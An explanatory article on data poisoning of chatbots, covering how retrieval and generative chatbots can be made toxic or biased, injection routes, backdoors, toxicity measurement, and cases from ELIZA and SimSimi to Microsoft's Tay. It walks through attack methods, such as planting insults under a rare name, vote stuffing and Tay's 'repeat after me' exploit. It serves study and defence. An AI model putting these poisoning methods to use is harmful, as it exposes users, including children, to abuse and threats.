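# Poisoning chatbots with toxic or biased conversation data

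## How a chatbot gets its replies and where bad data can enter

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, usually typed. Its replies come from rules that developers wrote, from records of conversations between people, or from a statistical model trained on such records. Some developers also feed users' messages back into the chatbot after release, because this is an inexpensive way to keep it up to date. Users can then influence its later replies, and a few use that influence to make it abusive or prejudiced. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and soon withdrew after it posted racist messages.

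Security researchers use the term "data poisoning" for deliberately adding text to the data a system learns from in order to change its later behaviour. The poisoned system may give toxic replies, which are likely to harm or distress a user, such as insults, threats, hate speech or sexual harassment. It may also give biased replies, which express a prejudiced or slanted opinion about a person, group or subject, often in polite words. How bad text gets in and how far it spreads depend on how the chatbot produces its replies.

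### Three kinds of chatbot

Suppose a user types "You hate me".

A rule-based chatbot matches the user's sentence to a pattern and fills in a prepared reply. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966 as an imitation of a psychotherapist, worked this way. *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021) explains it with the sentence "You hate me". This fits a pattern made up of any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The prepared reply begins "What makes you think I" and ends in "you", and the program fills the gap with the words between "you" and "me" in the user's sentence, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". Each pattern belongs to a ranked keyword, so the pattern for an informative word such as "everybody" is used before the pattern for "I". If no keyword matches, the program gives a stock reply like "Please go on". Weizenbaum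 wrote the patterns, ranks and prepared replies, and only the word "hate" came from the user.

A retrieval-based chatbot picks its reply from a store of existing sentences. The program turns the user's sentence and each stored sentence into a list of numbers that reflects the words in it, then finds the stored list most similar to the user's. It can reply with that best match or with whatever came after it in the original conversation. Suppose a user's message best matches a stored line, "I think you hate me", and the other person in that conversation answered "No, I was just tired". Under the second method, the user gets "No, I was just tired". If the other person had answered with an insult, the chatbot would repeat the insult word for word. The quality of the replies therefore depends heavily on who filled the store and what they put in it. Jurafsky and Martin mention COBOT, a chatbot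 from 2000 whose store combined film scripts, articles on alien abduction and the manifesto of the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski.

A generative chatbot composes its reply word by word, using a language model that assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "You hate me", the model might give "No" a high probability as the first word and "Yes" a lower one. The program picks a word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with new probabilities until the reply is complete. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) points out that the finished sentence need not appear in the training data. Many programs pick partly at random among the likely words, so the same input can get a polite reply once and a rude one the next time. Researchers therefore measure how often a generative chatbot's replies are toxic.

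Some chatbots combine retrieval with generation. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), the paper behind Facebook's BlenderBot, describes a version that retrieves a human-written reply and gives it to the language model as a starting point, because human replies tend to be livelier than the model's most probable ones.

A single formula in *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems* (2019) covers retrieval, generation and the mixture:

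$$\hat{Y} = \underset{Y \in \Omega}{\arg\max}\; P_\theta(Y \mid X, C)$$

Here *X* is the user's sentence, *C* is the conversation so far, Ω is the set of replies the program can choose from, and *P* is the score it gives to each candidate reply *Y*. The program returns the candidate with the highest score. Bad text can enter this formula in two places. In a retrieval-based chatbot, a user's insult can be added to Ω. In a generative chatbot, Ω already contains every sentence the vocabulary allows, including insults, and bad text changes θ, the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine the scores.

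### What training changes

Developers train a generative chatbot on context-response pairs. Each pair contains the last few turns of a conversation and the reply that followed. For example, the context might be "You forgot my birthday. You hate me" and the response "Of course not".

Training adjusts the weights so that the recorded reply becomes more probable. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, give the quantity that training tries to increase for each pair:

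$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log M_\theta(r_t \mid c,\, r_{<t})$$

Here *c* is the context, *r*ₜ is the *t*-th word of the recorded reply, and *M* is the probability the model assigns to that word given the context and the reply's earlier words. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be parts of words.) If the model starts by assigning the words "Of", "course" and "not" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the whole reply has a probability of 0.05, and the logarithms sum to about −3.0. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, the reply's probability rises to about 0.29 and the sum to about −1.2.

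The formula is the same whether or not the reply is kind, so if the recorded response is an insult, training makes that insult more probable. The model uses the same weights in every context, so the effect can also spread to sentences that never appeared next to an insult in the data. Only experiments can show how far it spreads.

Developers usually start with a language model that somebody has already trained on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Many current assistants also go through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful replies. Each stage uses its own data, and an attacker may have access to one stage but not another.

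### Echo, storage and learning

A chatbot that repeats something nasty a user typed may only be echoing that user. ELIZA's reply to "You hate me" reuses the word "hate" from the user's own sentence. ELIZA could also echo a remark later. When "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program saved a reworded copy, beginning for instance "Earlier you said your", and used it later in the chat when no other keyword matched. Generative chatbots can also echo earlier remarks, because the model takes in the preceding turns each time it composes a reply, though a new chat starts without them. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that chatbots tend to agree with toxic remarks in the conversation.

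Adding users' sentences to a retrieval-based chatbot's store of replies is more serious, because an insult from one user can then reach any later user whose input matches it. The chatbot repeats the insult verbatim, so the developer can at least search for it and delete it.

When a chatbot learns from its users, their words go into the training data and alter the model's weights. The chatbot may then produce insults that nobody typed, to people who typed nothing similar. To remove this behavior, the developer has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier copy, because the insults aren't stored as sentences that can be deleted.

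Bad text reaches people outside the conversation only if the chatbot stores it or learns from it. Public threads are a partial exception because bystanders can see the chatbot repeat the text there, but this doesn't change its replies in other conversations.

### Poisoning and elicitation

Elicitation means prompting a chatbot to give a bad reply without changing what it has learned. PARRY, a 1971 program that imitated a paranoid patient, was an early chatbot that users could provoke. Certain topics raised a variable that represented anger, and when it was high, the program chose from a set of hostile replies that users could not add to.

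In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates poisoning from other attacks by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker inserts or modifies training examples, while other attacks happen after deployment. Adding insults to a reply store involves no training in the strict sense, but it belongs with poisoning here because it changes what later users receive.

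Poisoning and crafted inputs also differ in whom they harm. Weeks and colleagues note that earlier studies of chatbot toxicity mostly devised inputs to draw out toxic replies, and they question how this would harm ordinary users, who do not type such inputs. After successful poisoning, a person who types a harmless greeting can get an abusive reply. You cannot tell from a screenshot of an abusive reply whether poisoning or a crafted input caused it. You also need the earlier turns of the chat and, preferably, some fresh chats by other people.

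A backdoor combines the two. It is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen word or feature, called the trigger. The attacker must use poisoning to plant it, and someone must then supply the trigger, possibly a user who doesn't know it is one.

### Ways in

Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, list several routes by which bad text reaches a chatbot's training data. Together with users' ratings, the main ones are these:

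- Conversations with the chatbot. In dialog-based learning, developers retrain a released chatbot at intervals on its recent conversations. The attacker controls only his own turns, in his own share of the conversations. This is a better position than it sounds, because developers normally train on the users' turns and leave out the chatbot's own, so as not to reinforce its mistakes. The attacker's insult therefore takes the place of the model reply.
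- Ratings. Developers often use people's judgements of which reply is better to train a second model that scores replies, and then train the chatbot towards high scores. An attacker who can only rate writes no text. He controls which existing replies count as good, so the chatbot has to produce a bad reply before he can reward it.
- Shared datasets. Anyone can upload a collection of conversations to a site such as Hugging Face, where developers exchange data and models. A supplier whom a developer pays for data can tamper with it too. Here the attacker writes both the context and the response, for as many pairs as he likes, but somebody else has to decide to use the file.
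- Public web text. The attacker posts on a forum or edits a page and waits for developers to collect it. He controls his own words, but not whether they end up in a training set or how much other text surrounds them. Some chatbots also look up web pages while composing a reply, and then the text can have an effect without any training.

Bad text also gets into training data without an attacker. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017) found biased and potentially offensive material in many of the dialogue datasets that researchers share. A model trained on forum posts can also pick up the way people treat each other there.

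### Why biased replies are harder to detect

Many toxic replies can be recognised by their vocabulary, but others are toxic only in context. Sun and colleagues give the example of "I think so", which is harmless unless it answers a hateful claim about an ethnic group. People also disagree about what counts as toxic. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) describes toxicity as subjective and dependent on context, which leads human labellers to agree less than they do on other language tasks.

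Bias is also a problem because it may involve no hostile words or tone. *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets* (2022) notes that a preconceived belief about a group can even be favourable to it. *Social Bias Frames* (2019) gives the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which insults nobody outright but implies that women are less qualified. The models tested in that paper were fairly good at judging whether a statement carried unwanted bias but poor at stating what the bias was.

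Still, some tools can detect biased replies. Cheruvu and colleagues tested two commercial services on replies that Sun and colleagues had collected. Google's Perspective API found 50.51% of the biased opinions and 84.0% of the replies that agreed with a toxic remark. OpenAI's moderation tool did better on the biased opinions, finding 83.72% of them and 69.5% of the agreeing replies. These cases were difficult by design, since annotators had confirmed that each reply looked safe when read without its context. A tool's results seem to depend a good deal on the kinds of text its makers designed it for.

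### Counting toxic replies

Experimenters usually report a response toxicity rate, the percentage of test inputs to which the chatbot gives a toxic reply. Weeks and colleagues, for example, used 1,000 clean and 1,000 toxic inputs in each trial and calculated a separate rate for each set. They then compared the results at different injection rates. The injection rate is the poisoned share of the data, but studies count it differently. Weeks and colleagues count conversations with at least one toxic turn, whereas Cheruvu and colleagues count context-response pairs. A ten-turn conversation in the 2023 experiment yields five pairs, so poisoning one pair in each of 10% of the conversations would poison only 2% of the pairs.

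Researchers have thousands of replies to judge, so they use a toxicity classifier, a program that labels text as toxic or not. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are toxic, and the classifier flags 69 replies, 66 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that are toxic, is 66/69, or 96%. Its recall, the share of toxic replies that it flags, is 66/100, or 66%. The experimenter would report a response toxicity rate of 6.9%, when the true rate is 10%.

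These invented counts are close to the real ones. The classifier of Weeks and colleagues had a precision of 95.8% and a recall of 65.9%. They chose high precision knowing that they would be more likely to understate toxicity than overstate it. The measured rate equals the true rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so a measured rate of 20% would correspond to a true rate of about 29%. This correction works only if the classifier does as well on chatbot replies as on the Wikipedia comments used to build it. It also fails when toxic replies are very rare. In the example above, the classifier wrongly flagged three of 900 harmless replies, and it would flag about as many from a chatbot that was never toxic. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point could then be noise.

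Developers use the same kind of classifier to clean training data. Low recall is a problem there too, because a filter with a recall of 66% leaves 34 of every 100 toxic examples in the data. If developers also use that classifier to score the finished chatbot, it will tend to miss the same kind of toxic text in the replies that it missed in the data.

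## Chatbots that stored what users typed, up to 2015

The first chatbots had no training data to poison, so users could corrupt a chatbot's replies to other people only by getting it to store what they typed. ELIZA's design made that very hard. By 2012, SimSimi, a popular phone app, was repeating whatever strangers had taught it.

### ELIZA and its forgotten teaching mode

ELIZA's rules were stored in a file called a script, separate from the program. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, mentions scripts in Welsh and German as well as English, and anyone who loaded a different script got a different character. During a chat, the program read the script but did not change it. ELIZA might repeat a user's insults back later in the same chat, but the next user started with the same script.

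Weizenbaum wrote that a "teacher" could keep improving ELIZA's language, but he didn't explain how. In 2021 researchers found a printout of the source code among his papers at MIT. Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running again on an emulated 1960s computer, as they describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025). The code contains a complete teaching mode. If the user types a plus sign, ELIZA stops the conversation, prints "PLEASE INSTRUCT ME" and accepts commands that add a rule, replace a reply or change a keyword's rank.

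In their demonstration, Lane and colleagues taught ELIZA to answer sentences containing "hi" with "goodbye" and the rest of the sentence. The rule failed on "hi to all my friends" because "my" had a higher rank, so ELIZA applied the rule for "my" first. After they raised the rank of "hi" to 9, ELIZA applied the new rule. When the user then enters a blank line, the program offers to save the edited script to disk.

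Someone at the terminal could therefore have added an abusive reply, ranked it above all others and saved it in a script. The reply would have reached only people who loaded that script, since ELIZA asks at the start which script to use. Teaching also required a deliberate command, so ordinary conversation, even if abusive, did not change the rules. Lane and colleagues think Weizenbaum abandoned the teaching mode because the computer already had text editors, and they mention no misuse of the mode.

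### ALICE, AIML and the "learn" instruction

ALICE, which Richard Wallace began developing in 1995, used ELIZA's method on a much larger scale. It had about 41,000 rules where ELIZA had about 200, and in 2000 and 2001 it won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most human-seeming program. Its rules are in AIML, a markup language that Wallace designed for people who could write a simple web page but were not programmers. Each rule, which AIML calls a category, pairs a pattern with a template for the reply, as in this invented example:

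```
<category>
  <pattern>YOU CAN NOT *</pattern>
  <template>Why are you so sure that I can't <person><star/></person>?</template>
</category>
```

If a user types "You can't help me," the program removes the punctuation and expands the contraction, which gives YOU CAN NOT HELP ME. The asterisk matches the last two words, the "star" tag copies them into the reply, and the "person" tag changes "me" to "you." The reply is "Why are you so sure that I can't help you?" If another category had the pattern YOU CAN NOT HELP ME, the program would use that one, because an exact word takes precedence over an asterisk.

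A person called the botmaster writes ALICE's categories. In the process that Wallace describes in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*, the program logs inputs for which it has no complete match, and the botmaster writes replies to the most common ones first. Users' words therefore influence ALICE only through the botmaster's judgement. If a thousand trolls typed the same insult, they could move it to the top of his list, but he would decide how ALICE should answer it.

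Wallace had considered a program that learned from its users without an editor. He objected that people could not be trusted to teach it accurate "facts", and that many users deliberately tried to sabotage the bot with false information. In *AIML 2.0 Working Draft*, Wallace (2014) makes a more practical complaint, describing the choice as "Creative writing vs. deleting garbage" because a self-teaching bot's database fills with nonsense that an editor must later delete.

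The same draft nevertheless gives botmasters an optional way to let users teach the bot. A template can contain a "learn" instruction, which builds a new category out of the conversation. For example, a botmaster can write a rule for sentences of the form "Remember that X is Y" and put "learn" in its template. If a user then types "Remember that Jupiter is a planet", the bot adds a category with the pattern WHAT IS JUPITER and the template "a planet", and can answer that question from then on.

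With "learn", only the user who taught the category can get its reply. A second instruction, "learnf", saves the category in a file that the bot uses with everybody. If a botmaster chooses "learnf" for the Jupiter rule, any user can teach the bot a reply that it can then give to any other user. Because exact words take precedence, a planted WHAT IS JUPITER overrides the botmaster's own general rule for WHAT IS followed by anything.

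If the botmaster has already written a category for WHAT IS JUPITER, the user's category duplicates it, and the draft suggests three policies for handling duplicates when the bot loads its files. The bot can keep the category that loads first, which protects the botmaster's reply as long as his files load before the learned ones. It can keep the one that loads last, in which case the user's reply may replace his. Or it can keep both and choose at random, so the planted reply comes up about half the time. None of these policies helps with subjects the botmaster never wrote about.

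A rule-based chatbot without either instruction cannot be poisoned by talking to it. Experience Magazine's *When users get mean these chatbots sass back* (2020) reports that abusive messages, swearing and sex talk appear in around 30% of the inputs to Mitsuku, an AIML chatbot by Steve Worswick. If Mitsuku had saved every input for all users, it would have taken in a lot of abuse without any organised attack. Its makers, who now call it Kuki, say that it can learn details within one user's conversation but learns nothing globally unless a human supervisor approves. This approval step stops a troll from changing the shared rules on his own. The makers also advertise Kuki as impervious to toxicity, but supervisors can make mistakes and an author can write a rude reply.

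### MegaHAL's word-transition model

Jason Hutchens entered MegaHAL in the 1998 Loebner contest. It learned from every input, so it had no teaching command. It composed new sentences from counts of which words followed which, rather than using prepared replies.

Hutchens explains in *How MegaHAL Works* that MegaHAL splits the input into words and the spaces or punctuation between them, and treats both as symbols. One model predicts the next symbol from the previous four, which in practice means from the previous two words. A second model does the same backwards. To reply, MegaHAL takes a keyword from the user's input, extends the sentence forwards with the first model, and then works back to the beginning with the second. It can produce hundreds of candidate replies in a second. After showing one of them, it updates both models with what the user typed.

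Suppose MegaHAL has seen "you are" ten times, followed six times by "right", three times by "late" and once by "stupid". The probability of "stupid" after "you are" is 0.1. If a troll then types "you are stupid" ten times, "stupid" will have followed "you are" in 11 of 20 cases. Its probability rises to 0.55, and more than half of the candidate replies that continue from "you are" will contain it.

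The program doesn't simply show the most probable candidate, though. It prefers the one in which the user's keywords are most surprising, and Hutchens measures surprise with this formula:

$$I(w \mid s) = -\log_2 P(w \mid s)$$

Here *w* is the keyword and *s* is the sequence of symbols before it. If a user's own message contains "stupid" as a keyword, the troll's repetitions lower the surprise of finding that word after "you are" from 3.3 to 0.9. MegaHAL is then more likely to choose a sentence that puts "stupid" somewhere unusual. The repetitions therefore make the insult more common among the candidate sentences but can make some of those candidates less likely to be chosen. Hutchens gives no measurements showing which effect was larger.

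MegaHAL's model stores transitions between words rather than whole sentences, so it can also combine what two strangers typed. Suppose one person types "the new teacher is a friend of mine" and another types "your brother is a liar". Both "friend" and "liar" can now follow "is a", so MegaHAL might produce "the new teacher is a liar", which neither person typed. To prevent this, an administrator would have to remove the second person's words and rebuild the counts.

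Hutchens put MegaHAL on the web in early 1997, and hundreds of people talked to it every day. They taught it to respond to sentences in French, Greek, Japanese and several other languages. One man was annoyed that it had learned more about his personal life than he wanted it to know. A clergyman spent hours teaching it about the love of Jesus and kept getting blasphemous replies. Hutchens says most users were content to type rude words to see what would happen.

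These stories are good evidence that MegaHAL absorbed what people typed, but weaker evidence of poisoning. The blasphemy might have come from earlier users, or the program might have mixed the clergyman's own religious words into other text, since Hutchens says MegaHAL mostly produced gibberish.

### Jabberwacky and Cleverbot

Rollo Carpenter's chatbots, Jabberwacky and later Cleverbot, reused whole sentences that visitors had typed. In an exchange printed in The Register's *Do Artificial Intelligence Chatbots look like their programmers?* (2006), Carpenter wrote that Jabberwacky by then held 11 million lines, not 5 million as had been claimed, and had no "pre-programmed rhetorical tricks". Everything it could say came from the contexts in which lines had occurred before. In a Guardian interview quoted by Planet Littera, he described the idea as a feedback loop in which today's conversations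 would build better ones tomorrow.

According to MIT Technology Review's *How To Be Human* (2006), the program analysed every utterance with what Carpenter called contextual pattern recognition and drew on a database when a user asked it something. Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human* gives a later figure of about 65 million stored conversations and reports that Cleverbot's responses mimicked earlier responses from people. Carpenter called it a "conversational Wikipedia". Shah (2016), in *do you think that clever bot could be revolutionary*, contrasts Cleverbot, which captured whole sentences from its users, with chatbots that build new sentences from the rules of a language.

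Like other chatbots that stored what users typed, Cleverbot could repeat one user's insult to another. It could also multiply insults through a feedback loop. If it gave a user an insulting line and the user answered with a worse one, it would store the worse one as an example of how people respond to that line. Cleverbot's stored lines came from people who knew they were typing to a machine, whereas the makers of Lee Luda, a later Korean chatbot, filled its store from people's private messages. If Cleverbot's users behaved anything like Mitsuku's visitors, a good deal of what they typed was abuse.

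The effect on Cleverbot's replies is hard to judge because Carpenter does not appear to have published the formula for matching a new message to old ones, the weight given to repeated or recent lines, or the filters that removed bad ones. A rival developer, writing in Game Developer, described the result as a contradictory mash-up of random human chat with no clear personality. This is a competitor's opinion, but one would expect such a mix when thousands of people supply the lines. A store like this can contain remarks that express any prejudice and others that oppose it, and the matching formula determines which the user sees.

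### The odds of getting a planted reply

Carpenter's formula is unknown, so this example uses a simple retrieval-based chatbot with invented numbers. Suppose its store contains 1,000 harmless replies to "hello", and a troll adds 50 insults. If the program picks a reply uniformly at random, a user who types "hello" gets an insult about 4.8% of the time (50 in 1,050). A user who says hello on ten different days has about a 39% chance of getting at least one insult. The troll would have to add another 950 insults to make half of all the replies insulting.

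A large store of pairs protects common greetings, but the troll can have much more effect on rare questions. Suppose nobody has ever asked the chatbot about a particular pupil, and the troll plants one pair consisting of her name and an insult. The chatbot has no other response to choose from, so everyone who types her name gets the insult. If the store contains ten million pairs, the injection rate is only 0.00001%, but the response toxicity rate for this input is 100%. Assistants that look things up on the web have a similar difficulty when only one page covers a subject.

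Few developers would choose replies completely at random. If the program gives each reply a weight *w* and picks in proportion to the weights, the chance of a planted reply is

$$P(\text{planted}) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{planted}} w_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{all}} w_i}$$

With equal weights, the chance of an insult is 50/1,050, as before. The weights can also come from users' votes. If every harmless greeting has two votes and every insult has one, the chance falls to 50/2,050, or 2.4%. But a troll and friends can vote too, and if they bring each insult to twenty votes, the chance rises to 1,000/3,000, or 33%. If the program always shows the reply with the most votes, they can concentrate on a single insult, and every user gets it once it has one more vote than the highest-voted harmless greeting.

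Favoring recent text changes how long an attack lasts. Suppose the program picks only from the latest 100 replies to "hello". Immediately after the troll's 50 insults, the chance of getting one is 50%. The next 50 harmless replies displace older harmless ones, so the chance stays the same, but the 50 after that displace the insults and reduce it to zero. If the program picked uniformly from the whole store, another 1,050 harmless replies would only halve the original 4.8%. A preference for recent text therefore helps a troll who keeps coming back but shortens the effect of a single attack.

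Similarity is the most complicated of the three because it decides which replies are candidates. Suppose a user asks "What do you think of Anna Berg?" and the store contains two sentences, a harmless "What do you think of cats?" and a planted "Tell me about Anna Berg". A crude program might compare the user's question with each stored sentence by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in both combined. The sentence about cats scores 5/8, or 0.63, and the planted one scores 2/10, or 0.20, so the user gets the reply about cats.

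Many retrieval programs give rare words more weight because they are better clues to the subject. If "Anna", "Berg" and "cats" count as 1 each and every other word counts as 0.1, the question about cats now scores 0.5/3.5, or 0.14, and the planted one scores 2.0/2.8, or 0.71. The chatbot therefore replies with the insult, even though the troll never typed the user's question. The weighting helps the chatbot stay on the subject, but it also means that most ways of asking about a named person can bring up an insult stored about her. For "hello", on the other hand, strict matching protects users from insults stored under a different phrase.

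### SimSimi

SimSimi had a built-in feature for planting question-and-answer pairs. The South Korean company ISMaker launched the chatbot in 2002 and later released it as a phone app. IBTimes UK's *What is SimSimi?* explains that users could teach it answers to words and phrases. According to its own description in Apple's App Store, SimSimi learns pairs of questions and answers from many people and uses them in its chats. Anyone can teach the shared version, "Everyone's SimSimi". A troll could therefore specify both the question and the reply, whereas with Cleverbot he had to hope that the program would pick up his line and use it in the right place.

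The first big trouble came in Thailand, where users taught SimSimi to swear and to criticise leading politicians. In early February 2012, the technology press reported that Thailand had banned the app. A toxicity classifier would have helped mainly with the swearing. The app presented every reply as its own, so readers couldn't tell whether one person had taught it that reply or thousands agreed with it.

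In Ireland, children used SimSimi against other children. The Journal's *What is SimSimi and how has it been used* (2017) reports that a parent found "vile, disgusting comments" about her daughter in the app. One critic told The Journal that if SimSimi didn't recognise a phrase, such as someone's name, a user could attach any remark to it, and everyone who then mentioned the name would see that remark. This is the rare-question case, with a real child's name in place of Anna Berg's. Irish schools were believed to have written to parents about the app. Access in the Republic of Ireland ended on 29 March 2017, though according to IBTimes UK the app remained available in Northern Ireland and the rest of the UK.

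A year later, in April 2018, SimSimi was accused in Brazil of sending sexual language, bullying and even death threats, which caused particular alarm because so many of its users were children. The service stopped in Brazil that month. The developer did not dispute that the app was doing harm, and said the suspension was inevitable given its negative effect on Brazilian society over the preceding days. A chatbot like this can send someone a threat that a stranger typed long before, when nobody knew who would receive it.

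Nobody appears to have published a count of the bad replies in any of the three countries. The reports establish that planted replies reached people, and in Ireland's case they explain the method, but they don't show how often an ordinary chat turned abusive. Public attention probably made the problem worse for a while, because people who read that a chatbot swears will try to make it swear, and some will teach it new examples.

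SimSimi had returned to Apple's Brazilian store by August 2024. The company's listing there describes personal SimSimis, each owned and managed by one user, and a way to control SimSimi's "bad words". The owner is in charge of the chatbot's replies, much as a botmaster is in AIML, but the owner may be the bully. The Irish case shows that filtering words can miss harmful replies. "Nobody in her class likes her" contains no bad words, but as a reply to a girl's name it could do as much harm as an insult.

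### Letting users remove what other users taught

Another possible defence is to let users clean the store themselves. In *Did I Say Something Wrong?*, Chkroun and Azaria (2018) built Safebot, a chatbot that learned in much the same way as SimSimi. They tried this defence on it with only four people. The first person taught an empty Safebot 15 replies. The second was told to make it rude and taught it 52 more, most of them offensive. Safebot then answered even innocent questions with abuse, which is hardly surprising, since the second person had supplied 78% of its 67 replies.

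The third person only chatted with Safebot. When it gave her an offensive reply, she objected with remarks like "Watch your language", and the program moved the reply from its store to a separate collection of malicious ones. From then on, it compared each new lesson with that collection and rejected any that were too similar. The fourth person tried to teach it two offensive replies, and it rejected one but learned the other.

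One success in two attempts is almost no evidence of the filter's accuracy, and Chkroun and Azaria point out that the filter had only one user's complaints to work with. The design is plausibly better than a fixed list of swear words because users can object to a cruel sentence made of polite words, but someone has to receive the sentence first. If classmates teach a chatbot to respond to a girl's name with an insult, the people most likely to type the name may be the girl herself and those classmates.

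Trolls can also abuse the complaints. A user who objects to every harmless reply could make Safebot delete what it had learned and reject similar lessons from honest users. To guard against this, Chkroun and Azaria treat a teacher as malicious only after at least three of the teacher's replies have drawn complaints. This gives honest teachers some protection, but a single false complaint still removes a reply.

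## Microsoft's Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Twitter users dictated many of the worst posts word for word. Nobody outside Microsoft appears to have shown that Tay learned the others from users, so the public record does not establish the common account that users trained Tay to be racist within a day.

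### What Microsoft announced

Microsoft Research and the Bing search engine team developed Tay, a chatbot that imitated an American woman aged 18 to 24 on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft said it was researching "conversational understanding". According to the company, the developers built Tay by "mining relevant public data" and adding material from a staff that included improvisational comedians (quoted in Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019, *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*). Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Microsoft had anonymised the public data, and that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its language to particular people.

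Microsoft also promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. On launch day, one of the developers told BuzzFeed, more narrowly, that Tay got smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you" (quoted in Walker, 2016). A chatbot can do that by keeping notes on each user, without changing its replies to anyone else. Microsoft didn't make clear whether Tay kept such notes, used what people typed to change its replies to everybody, or did both.

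Tay's technology came from XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in 2014. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that both programs stored "conversation scenarios" taken from recorded online conversations, searched them during a chat and used them to rank possible answers. XiaoIce's developers claimed that its scenarios covered 51% of common human conversations and that it had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop". If Tay worked the same way, it was at least partly a retrieval-based chatbot with a growing store, and it could have repeated one user's insult to another, as Cleverbot could.

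That is very uncertain, because the claims about the loop and the 51% are about XiaoIce, not Tay. Microsoft declined to tell NPR (2016) how it had written Tay's algorithm. An anonymous blog commenter who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay described it as a search engine. This would fit retrieval, but the claim is unverified.

New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* mentions that Tay had prepared responses on sensitive subjects such as the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police had put in a chokehold in 2014. It also had games. In one, "repeat after me", Tay posted back whatever the user typed next. In another, it circled a face in a photograph and added a caption.

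### Sixteen hours online

Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog by the social scientist Russell Thomas, reconstructs Tay's first day from posts on Twitter and on 4chan, an anonymous discussion site known for pranks and offensive language. The first 4chan thread about Tay began at 11:00. For almost six hours its participants sent Tay offensive messages more or less at random, and Thomas found no sign that they knew how the program worked. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the repeat function. Five minutes later somebody posted instructions and an example on 4chan, after which any reader of the thread could make Tay post almost any sentence.

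A retrospective in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, also describes a 4chan post that urged people to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and anti-Semitic language. The trolls were therefore coordinated in the sense that they encouraged each other and shared a trick, but neither account describes a plan made before the launch.

Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, an average of 100 a minute. Microsoft deleted many of the offensive ones and took the chatbot offline.

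The account came back on 30 March and sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, according to Know Your Meme. It repeatedly posted "You are too fast, please take a rest". These tweets mentioned Tay's own username, so the program may have been replying to itself. It also posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police. Microsoft told CNBC that it had reactivated the account by mistake, and switched it off again. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues describe the episode as the launch of a renewed Tay that behaved even worse. The repeated tweets fit Microsoft's explanation better, since a company is unlikely to relaunch a product in that state on purpose.

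### Posts that users dictated

BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reproduces an exchange in which a user tried to get an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay. Tay declined to comment on such issues. The user then started the repeat game and dictated a remark, which Tay posted. Tay had just refused the same person, so the repeat function explains the change much better than anything Tay might have learned in between.

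Users dictated many of Tay's offensive posts, and possibly almost all of them. The Verge, in an article copied in the AI Incident Database, searched through Tay's tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer went further in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), writing that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause was almost always dictation. However, he gave no exact count, his full analysis is unpublished, and he described the exchanges he did publish as a small, non-random set.

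The dictation was easy to miss because most people saw screenshots rather than the threads. Ottenheimer explains that trolls captured only the last step, so the screenshots showed Tay's offensive post without the user's instruction.

When Tay repeated words a user had dictated, this didn't necessarily affect its replies to anyone else. Thomas first wrote that the dictated words entered Tay's language system and became available for later replies. He withdrew the claim after searching for later uses of those words and finding none. His search was informal, so it doesn't rule out that Tay reused some of them.

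Nobody outside Microsoft knows for certain why Tay had this function. Thomas found "repeat after me" rules among those published for ALICE, the AIML chatbot, and suggested that Microsoft's developers had used such rules and forgotten to remove this one. Thomas had no access to Tay's code and admitted he might be wrong, though Ottenheimer calls this proof. A rule this simple is easy to write from scratch. Alex Kantrowitz, the BuzzFeed reporter, told NPR (WRVO, 2016) that Microsoft had programmed the function as a game. Tay's developers seem to have supplied it themselves, though Ottenheimer calls it a backdoor.

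### Posts that nobody dictated

Trolls also misused the photograph game by sending Tay a picture of Hitler to caption. This was elicitation too, and the trolls didn't have to write any offensive text.

Other posts were replies in ordinary exchanges. A user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay about its taste in music and mentioned Taylor Swift, Tay replied with a crude remark about rape that named her. Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up.

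Tay could have learned replies like these from trolls, but they could also have come from other sources. Thomas thinks the program built the Gervais sentence by linking Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, which often occur together in a large body of text, and putting them into the wrong frame. The remark about rape could have come from the public data Microsoft collected before the launch. "It was made up" is a harmless answer to many questions, so a program that matches questions loosely could have taken it from a conversation about a film or a rumour.

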